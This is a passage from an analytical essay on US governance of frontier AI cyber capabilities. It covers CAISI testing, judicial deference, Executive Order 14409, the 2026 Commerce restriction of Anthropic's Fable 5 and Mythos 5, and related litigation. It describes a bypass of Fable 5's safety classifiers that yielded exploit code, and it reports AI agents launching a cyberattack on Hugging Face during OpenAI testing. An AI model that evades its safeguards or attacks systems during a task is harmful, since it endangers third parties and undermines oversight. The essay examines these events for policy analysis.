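- the dates on which CAISI received each important piece of evidence and let the developer respond to it
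- answers to the developer's main objections, and to any milder remedy it proposed
- a summary that leads the judge to the evidence for each conclusion

If CAISI later switched benchmarks, it would have to explain why, but it would not have to prove the new benchmark was better.

Surviving review wouldn't show that CAISI was right, because on the same evidence a judge might also have upheld a finding that the model fell below the threshold. Few people could challenge that second finding in court. Someone who fears a future cyberattack would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require, and courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

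### When the evidence is secret

So far the developer has been able to see the test, but the government might have reason to keep it secret. A developer that knows the tasks in a hacking benchmark can train its model to fail them, and attackers could use the tasks too. If the government classifies the benchmark, though, the developer learns only that its model crossed the threshold, so it can't check for mistakes like the setup error in UK AISI's Zero Energy test.

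Judges can read secret documents in private, or let lawyers with security clearances see them. But in the lead case, the judges learned the science by watching the manufacturers attack each study and EPA defend it. A judge reading thousands of pages of classified logs would have no such help and might well just trust the agency. CAISI could make this less likely by letting a few of the developer's engineers obtain clearances and inspect the test. It could also run a similar public benchmark and show that the two tests give similar results.

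Trade secrets cause trouble when a rival or a safety group challenges an approval, because the challenger may never have seen the evidence the agency relied on, like the material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. A developer that sues over its own model doesn't have this problem, since it already has its own data. Courts expect agencies to disclose the essential facts behind a decision, but it is hard to say how much an agency could redact before a judge ruled that it had failed to do so.

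Congress could also keep judges out almost entirely. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which the Supreme Court let the CIA director decide whether dismissing an employee served the "interests of the United States". The justices relied partly on the agency's duty to protect intelligence sources. Courts might treat an AI law with similar wording the same way. The Administrative Procedure Act also doesn't cover the president's own decisions, so a developer would need some other legal ground to challenge one.

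### Delay

Kavanaugh complained in *Seven County* that intrusive review leads agencies to take more time and write longer reports to protect themselves. The board had approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had not begun when the Court ruled in May 2025, a delay long enough for a frontier model to be long out of date.

Judges' share of the delay is less clear. Columbia Law School cites a study that found only one in 450 decisions under the environmental statute led to a lawsuit between 2001 and 2013. Agencies also win most of these cases. Fear of a lawsuit may have slowed the other decisions, as Kavanaugh believed, but a count of lawsuits doesn't measure that. Courts also sometimes hurry agencies. EPA had worked on the lead rule for nearly three years when the D.C. Circuit, in a suit by an environmental group, gave it 30 days to finish. Judge George MacKinnon, who dissented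 in *Ethyl*, blamed that deadline for a flawed rule.

Defenders of close review can cite an earlier stage of the same rule. EPA first derived a safe level from an equation that predicted the lead in a person's blood directly from the lead in the air. After the manufacturers pointed out that the equation ignored large differences in diet, EPA dropped it and built a more modest case, which survived review in court. No judge was involved when EPA made the change, but an agency has more reason to take criticism seriously when a court may later read its answer. CAISI could benefit in the same way if a developer's engineers found a fault in its test.

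Much depends on what happens to an AI model while the case is pending. In *Ohio*, the justices suspended EPA's plan before any court had made a final ruling on whether it was lawful. If a judge suspended the refusal of a license, the developer could publish the model's files before the court ruled. A developer whose refusal stayed in force might win a year later, after demand for the model had gone. Congress could require courts to decide such cases within a few weeks, but judges would then have very little time to learn the science.

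## Do expert agencies have the knowledge and the independence to decide?

American courts will accept an agency's reasonable finding about a model even if they would have reached a different one. This deference makes sense only if the agency's staff know more than a judge and report what they actually found.

### What an agency's staff can learn

Caputo traces the argument for expert agencies to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads because judges and legislators had neither the speed nor the technical knowledge to do it. A century later, judges were still deferring to agencies on hard questions. "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," Justice John Paul Stevens admitted while the Supreme Court was deliberating over Chevron.

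An AI agency can hire specialists who work only on AI. They see successive models from the same developer, so they can compare a strange result with earlier ones. Staff with security clearances can read intelligence about how foreign hackers work, which helps them judge how much a model would add to an attacker's abilities. The agency can also replace a test when models become too capable for it. UK AISI did this when it spent five months building the Zero Energy network, and a court or legislative committee seems unlikely to do the same.

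CAISI has had regular contact with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, when they agreed to let it test their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

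### Testing by permission

CAISI's testing depends on the developers' consent. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, counts the testing's voluntary nature in its favor because it needs no new law. But a company that dislikes one report can decline to hand over its next model, and CAISI's staff know this when they write the report. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish the results.

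The British institute has the same problem. Zero Energy measured what OpenAI's models could do with their safeguards off, and outsiders can generally run a closed model without safeguards only if its developer supplies a special version. Evidence from inside a company is even harder to get. METR saw Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic then decided what METR could publish. A government agency, however good its scientists, would need legal power to get the same data from a company that objected.

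Publication gives outsiders some protection against a tester that has become too friendly or too timid. UK AISI published the conditions of its Zero Energy test, including those that had made the break-in easier. CAISI's work has become harder to follow. Later in May, the government web page describing the three new agreements disappeared. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, which carried a Reuters report, reported that the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's own site. Officials did not immediately explain the change.

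In June, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). By then, CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations. Companies would still submit models, but most of the results would stay inside the government.

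### Capture and caution

An agency is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. An AI agency is at risk because it learns much of what it knows from the developers, who also employ most of the people it would like to hire. Capture does not require bribery. In 2002 export officials raised the limit on fast computers largely because the computer industry had told them what it would soon be selling.

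Developers also have influence in legislatures and courts, so having several bodies test the same model and publish their results is a better protection than moving the decision there. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra were less dramatic than UK AISI's, and anyone can read both and ask why. That possibility gives an agency more reason to avoid leniency than it would have if its reports were secret.

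Officials can also be too cautious, because everyone will know who approved a model that helped criminals shut down a hospital, but hardly anyone notices a wrongful refusal. Suppose a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Officials should then block a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10%. An official who expects full blame for an attack, but only a fifth of the blame for a useful model that never appears, will lower that threshold to 0.2 / (0.2 + 9), or about 2%. In the earlier example, a model still had a 2.5% chance of being dangerous after a clean test. This official would block every model whatever its test result, so testing would be pointless.

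A legislature can correct for this by writing the 10% into the law and asking the agency only for the probability. But it can't assume that officials will always lean toward caution, because their superiors may want models released quickly. The present administration says it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

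### Technologists and questions of value

Even an honest and well-informed agency may have the wrong kind of expert. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) criticizes American officials for repeatedly handing AI policy to computer scientists, although much of it concerns economics, law, medicine or labor. Only four of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee had nontechnical backgrounds.

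Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress set up to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. The resource was meant to help people outside the big technology companies, who supposedly couldn't afford enough computing power to compete. Economists are the right people to test that claim, but Congress required the task force's 12 leaders to be technical experts. The Biden administration added an economist and a policy expert in supporting roles. The 104-page final report contained detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier to entry, so the engineers may have designed a solution to a problem that hardly existed. That research would need checking before anyone scrapped the idea. Mittelsteadt doesn't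 call for scrapping it, but criticizes the task force for never checking whether the problem was real.

The same thing could happen in a decision about whether to release a model. A machine-learning researcher can measure how often the model breaks into a test network, but the person who runs a hospital's computers knows far better how long the hospital takes to install an update. Neither has special authority on how many deaths are an acceptable risk.

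Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist, still thinks most government bodies have too few technologists, and cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. But Mittelsteadt wants Congress to stop requiring technical leaders by law, and agencies to hire other kinds of expert too. A wider range of experts would improve an agency's forecasts, but it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

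### What the Supreme Court did to independent agencies

For ninety years, Congress's standard way of protecting experts from politicians was to put an agency under a board whose members served fixed terms. The president could dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and so not really executive.

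Six Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. President Trump had told Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but had not accused her of doing the job badly. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, that the commission uses such power when it makes binding rules and sues companies, and that voters can hold a president responsible for officials only if the president can fire them. The official summary of the decision, which is not part of the opinion, adds that independence does not lead to a "promised land of technocratic governance" and often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress.

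Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had designed to make nonpartisan decisions based on technical knowledge (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *A President Unbound*, published by the California Law Review, argues that the majority had to prove that the agencies' commissioners exercise the president's power, but only assumed it.

The ruling didn't reduce CAISI's independence, because CAISI was never an independent commission. It is an office in the Commerce Department, and presidents could always fire the commerce secretary. Three weeks before *Slaughter*, White House officials could tell CAISI to stop publishing because it already had to follow such instructions. The ruling does limit what Congress can create in the future. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*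 (2026), Congress probably can't protect the members of any commission that exercises executive power from being fired without cause. A new AI commission that licensed models would exercise that power, so the president could probably fire its members at will.

The scientists who run the tests may also be vulnerable to dismissal. The justices did not say whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers, or what happens to civil servants' job protections. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, who thinks the ruling's language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. Caputo notes that the administration has separately moved some career officials into posts from which it can dismiss them at will.

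### How much a finding is worth afterwards

If the president can fire the people who made a finding, whether it still counts as expert depends partly on whether it clears or flags a model. In the earlier example, a test cleared 785 of 1,000 models, including 20 dangerous ones. Suppose political appointees get the agency to clear half of the 215 models it would have flagged, without regard to which ones are dangerous. The agency would then clear about 893 models, including 60 dangerous ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous would rise from 2.5% to 6.7%, although the scientists had not changed their test. A flagged model would still have a 37% chance of being dangerous.

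So a finding loses some of its value if the president welcomes it, but not if it is unwelcome. If a president disliked a particular developer, the pressure would run the other way, and readers should distrust flags raised against that developer. Outsiders can make these adjustments only roughly, because they seldom know how strong the pressure was. Courts help a little, because an agency that gives in still has to write down reasons that fit the evidence, at least when someone can challenge its decision.

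Congress has other ways to protect experts. The Congressional Research Service suggests that it could require a supermajority vote, so that a commission balanced between the parties would need at least one vote from the minority. Congress could also set a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present. But if the president fires the minority's members, as Trump did at the FTC, such rules may leave a commission unable to act. A developer would benefit from this if the law allowed it to release a model unless the commission objected.

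*Slaughter* may also leave room for a body that only tests models and reports what it finds, because the Supreme Court did not rule out protection from removal for the head of an agency that exercises no executive power. Congress might therefore give such a body's director a fixed term and leave licensing to someone the president can fire. But the body would need developers to hand over their models, and a power to compel them would look a lot like enforcing the law against private companies, which the justices treat as executive. Granting that power could therefore let the president dismiss the director, while withholding it would leave the body dependent on the companies' goodwill.

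### Caputo's trap

Caputo thinks American government has been stuck in the capability-accountability trap since 1887, becoming harder to oversee as it gains the expertise needed for each new technology. Courts and legislators responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, and over the decades these requirements accumulated and became a burden themselves. Caputo sees *Slaughter* and the end of Chevron deference as attempts to make government understandable again by moving power to institutions that people can identify. He accepts that accountability had eroded, but thinks the Supreme Court is restoring it by making government less capable just as advanced AI requires it to be more capable.

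He distinguishes between knowing who made a decision and understanding why. *Slaughter* helps with the first, because voters can blame the president if an AI agency clears a dangerous model. *Slaughter* doesn't help them find out whether the tests were any good.

For the second, Caputo would have agencies and their overseers use AI. An agency could use it to sort thousands of comments, and a judge or a congressional committee could use it to find the assumptions on which a long technical record depends. For each AI system behind a decision, the agency would keep a dossier on its purpose, versions and test results. If a new version in effect changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a public procedure again. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would defer to an agency when it had audited its AI tools against set standards of accuracy and fairness,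 rather than because its staff are experts.

The proposal covers the AI that agencies use. It would apply if CAISI used an AI system to read thousands of pages of logs and count the successful break-ins, but it would not by itself give a court a reason to trust CAISI's tests of a developer's model. But the idea extends fairly naturally to those tests. A judge who can't evaluate a hacking benchmark might still check whether independent specialists had repeated the test, and whether the agency had tested the version of the model that the developer released.

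Even if an audit shows that a tool usually classifies logs correctly, the tool may still be wrong about a disputed run. An agency that chose its own audit standards could also choose easy ones. And the best tool may well come from one of the developers under review.

### Executive Order 14409

While academics were debating how to make expert decisions easier to inspect, the White House moved the most important such decision in the United States into a classified program. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides where the threshold lies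 but must consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The order gave the director of NIST a consulting role in designing the process and does not mention CAISI.

A developer can ask the government whether its model counts. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. As Just Security points out, mandatory licensing would have required a statute.

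Others doubt that developers are free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also describes it as de facto licensing. In June the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and developers that remember this may not treat later invitations as optional. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

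The order is strongest on knowledge, at least about hacking. The NSA's staff can compare a model with real attackers' methods, and it is harder to train a model to fail a benchmark that is secret. But the process covers only cyber capabilities, so it will not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short, that major developers might stay out, and that the order provides no new money. A month is enough to run a finished benchmark many times, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into Zero Energy. But METR needed eleven weeks to study a single question inside Anthropic, so a month is not long for finding abilities that nobody thought to test for.

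A single number also can't describe a model's risk, whoever sets it. Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, published or classified, should only pick out the models that need a closer look. Officials would then consider how widely the developer plans to release the model and whether later training has changed it.

The order is weak on independence. The NSA's director is subordinate to the president and must consult White House officials before deciding. The agency probably depends less on the AI industry than CAISI does, but it has its own interest, because it uses undisclosed software flaws to gather intelligence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to examine a model's offensive as well as defensive uses. If the NSA wants to use a model itself, it may not be the best judge of who else should have access.

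### The rules that only some companies have read

Officials met the 60-day deadline, and they did not have to publish a proposal or take comments. On August 4 the administration went over the finished framework with companies in private meetings. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the administration would not publish it. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that can see it.

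Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the framework's secrecy favors large companies, because open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Those developers may soon need to know the rules, since officials have considered extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

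More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." He seems right. Attackers could learn from the benchmark's tasks, but it is hard to see what they would gain from knowing how long a review lasts or how a developer can contest a designation.

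The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It also asked for the names of the trusted partners and for records showing the program's legal authority. On October 30 the government said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

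The government relied on exemptions for classified information, for material that another law protects, and for privileged internal documents. The privilege exemption usually covers drafts and advice, so it may not protect a finished policy. Judges are much more reluctant to question a classification.

Voters therefore know which official sets the threshold but can't tell whether it is too high or too low. Developers can't use the order to find out in court, because it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company that officials left out of the August meetings has to ask them to find out whether its next model is covered.

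## What happened when the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of new models, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organizations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, blocked requests that looked like hacking.

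Within days, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed these safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

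At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone.

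Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic, but it left Fable 5 restricted (Mayer Brown, 2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared mostly about who was using the technology, since they had a list of users for Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

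Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his announcement that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

### How serious was the weakness?

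Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which unlocks a specific behavior. A universal bypass would unlock a range of hacking abilities, and no tester had found one for Fable 5. As a safety margin, Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It later said that the Amazon technique had reached only a borderline behavior of this kind.

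Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models it tested could also write the code demonstrating the exploit. If these results are right, foreign hackers could get the same help from a Chinese model, which US export licensing can't stop.

Many security researchers agreed. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that more than 40 had signed an open letter by the Sunday after the shutdown. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the group, which argued that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers. Katie Moussouris, who has advised on international export controls, read the unpublished research after Anthropic gave her a copy. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique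 threat* reports her view that the model had done what defenders need every day, finding bugs, fixing them and testing the fix, and that this was not a bypass.

The government has said much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control office, answered questions at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread. When members of Congress pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. It is unclear whether CAISI had examined the bypass before June 12.

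Officials had a better case than they made in public. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with a set of safeguards, and outsiders had got past some of them within three days. The comparison with other models shows that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but the demonstration used easy, already known flaws, so it shows only the minimum that the technique can do. The important question was whether the same technique could have unlocked harder attacks. Anthropic says it exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the public can't check that.

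Anthropic's defenders also disagreed with the company about how dangerous the underlying model was. The open letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If the signatories are right, the safeguards mattered less than either Anthropic or the government believed.

### Who checked the repair?

Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. What the model gives away in those cases matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence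 of how the classifier handles new ones.

The cost was more false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post does not describe the tests or give the number of attempts or any figures from CAISI, and White House officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its assessments. The public therefore knows the government testers' verdict only from the company they were testing. If Anthropic reported it accurately, the verdict raises a question about the original order, because the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, which the order treated as inadequate.

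### What an "is informed" letter can do

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Under the department's regulations, officials can privately notify a company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

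The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, although his order covered every foreign national. He did not identify any military-intelligence use.

It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to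 train a copy. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, that argument would probably fail because the deemed-export rule excludes finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A judge would normally settle such a question without deferring to the agency, as the Supreme Court required in *Loper Bright*. But 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts actions under the export act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. A developer therefore can't use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that Commerce acted arbitrarily by ignoring other models that could do the same thing. The exemption also covers the provision *Loper Bright* relied on, so it's uncertain how much that ruling would help.

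A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the export act allows. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that access to a model is not an export. The restriction ended a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

Members of Congress could question Lutnick but couldn't make him answer quickly. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent him twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evaluations he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the export act's section on emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency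 review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

### The Pentagon case, which did go to court

Anthropic had already sued the government over a different restriction. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

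Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions in dispute. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access a model the military was already using. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that the designation was arbitrary and capricious and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

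On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas read this second statute to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. He also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute covered deceptive sabotage but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

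The judges drew opposite conclusions from the unpredictability of AI. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Katsas suggested that this, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify treating Claude as a risk. Lin saw the fact that every model is a black box as a reason not to single out Anthropic's. Much of the difference comes from the statutes, though, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one.

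On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the panel upheld remains in force for now.

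The D.C. Circuit ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, even though it had expedited the case, and in April it had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lawsuit that slow would have been useless against an 18-day restriction. But in San Francisco, the government had to produce its evidence and then gave up its main factual claim. Commerce never had to defend its evidence about Fable 5 in that way.

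### Speed without a standard

Commerce acted three days after the release, far faster than it could have written a rule. It could also use the Amazon researchers' unpublished report without making the bypass public. Both advantages would matter a great deal if a developer's safeguards failed badly. But the order worked only because Anthropic controlled access to the models. If the company had published the models' files, Commerce could not have recalled them.

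Whether the pause was worthwhile depends on who is right in the technical dispute. Anthropic could have repaired the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, so the alternative to the pause was leaving the model available for 18 days with a known weakness. If other models could do everything the bypass allowed, the pause prevented almost no harm while, by Anthropic's account, taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people. If the technique could have enabled more than that, the pause may have prevented serious attacks. Lutnick's letters and Kessler's testimony, as reported, contain no evidence that would settle the dispute.

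Other developers learned that Commerce could stop a release but not what would make it do so. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter, which said the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, but not how much risk was too much. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the same day it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, as the administration had asked. Kessler later said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

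The settlement also covered much more than the weakness. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of these commitments expanded work the company was already doing, and all of them may be good policy. But Anthropic and the administration negotiated them in private while the company's best models were restricted. A small developer might not be able to get a meeting with Lutnick, as one of Anthropic's founders could, and might not have computing power to offer.

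Both Anthropic and opponents of regulation objected to the process. Out of Control's post *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* rejects formal licensing but argues that unexplained orders are worse and that Congress should write clear standards. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Senator Mark Warner suspected that hostility toward Anthropic had influenced the decision, and the Pentagon dispute makes that plausible. But the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and it lifted the restriction on Anthropic within three weeks. We can't tell from one episode whether officials acted out of dislike for the company or caution about its model. We also can't tell how much giving reasons would have slowed Commerce down, because the department never gave any. Officials could have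 listed the abilities that worried them and the tests Anthropic had to pass without revealing how the bypass worked.

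## Can courts decide technical questions of AI safety themselves?

In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Rita Lin examined a decision that officials had already made, but a court can also be the first body to decide. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) launched the attack while OpenAI was testing them. Bonta is asking a San Francisco court to decide whether the company tested them safely, and the court has no agency finding to start from.

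A judge reviewing an agency's finding asks only whether it was reasonable. When a court decides first, the two sides gather the evidence, the plaintiff has to prove the case, and the judge or jury decides between them. Appeal courts largely accept the trial court's findings of fact, so the trial court gets much of the deference an agency would have had.

Someone can sue for damages or penalties, or ask a judge to stop a release before it does any harm. A federal bill drafted in 2026 would require the government to ask for such orders.

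### What counts as reasonable care

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the loss from that accident. Suppose round-the-clock monitoring of a test costs $5 million, and an escape by the agents would do $500 million of damage. If monitoring lowers the chance of an escape by two percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million, and a reasonable developer would pay for it. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, it prevents $2.5 million, and the developer can defend doing without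 it. Jurors rarely see the formula. The judge tells them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the experts argue about the numbers.

A developer can't escape liability just by showing that its rivals were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible device.

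A regulator that applied the usual civil standard of proof, more likely true than not, would allow a model with a 37% chance of being dangerous. Under the same standard, a jury in a negligence case could find that the developer had carelessly ignored a 2% risk it could have removed at little expense. Causation is harder for the plaintiff to prove. A hospital that can show only a 40% chance that the model made an attack possible will usually win no damages.

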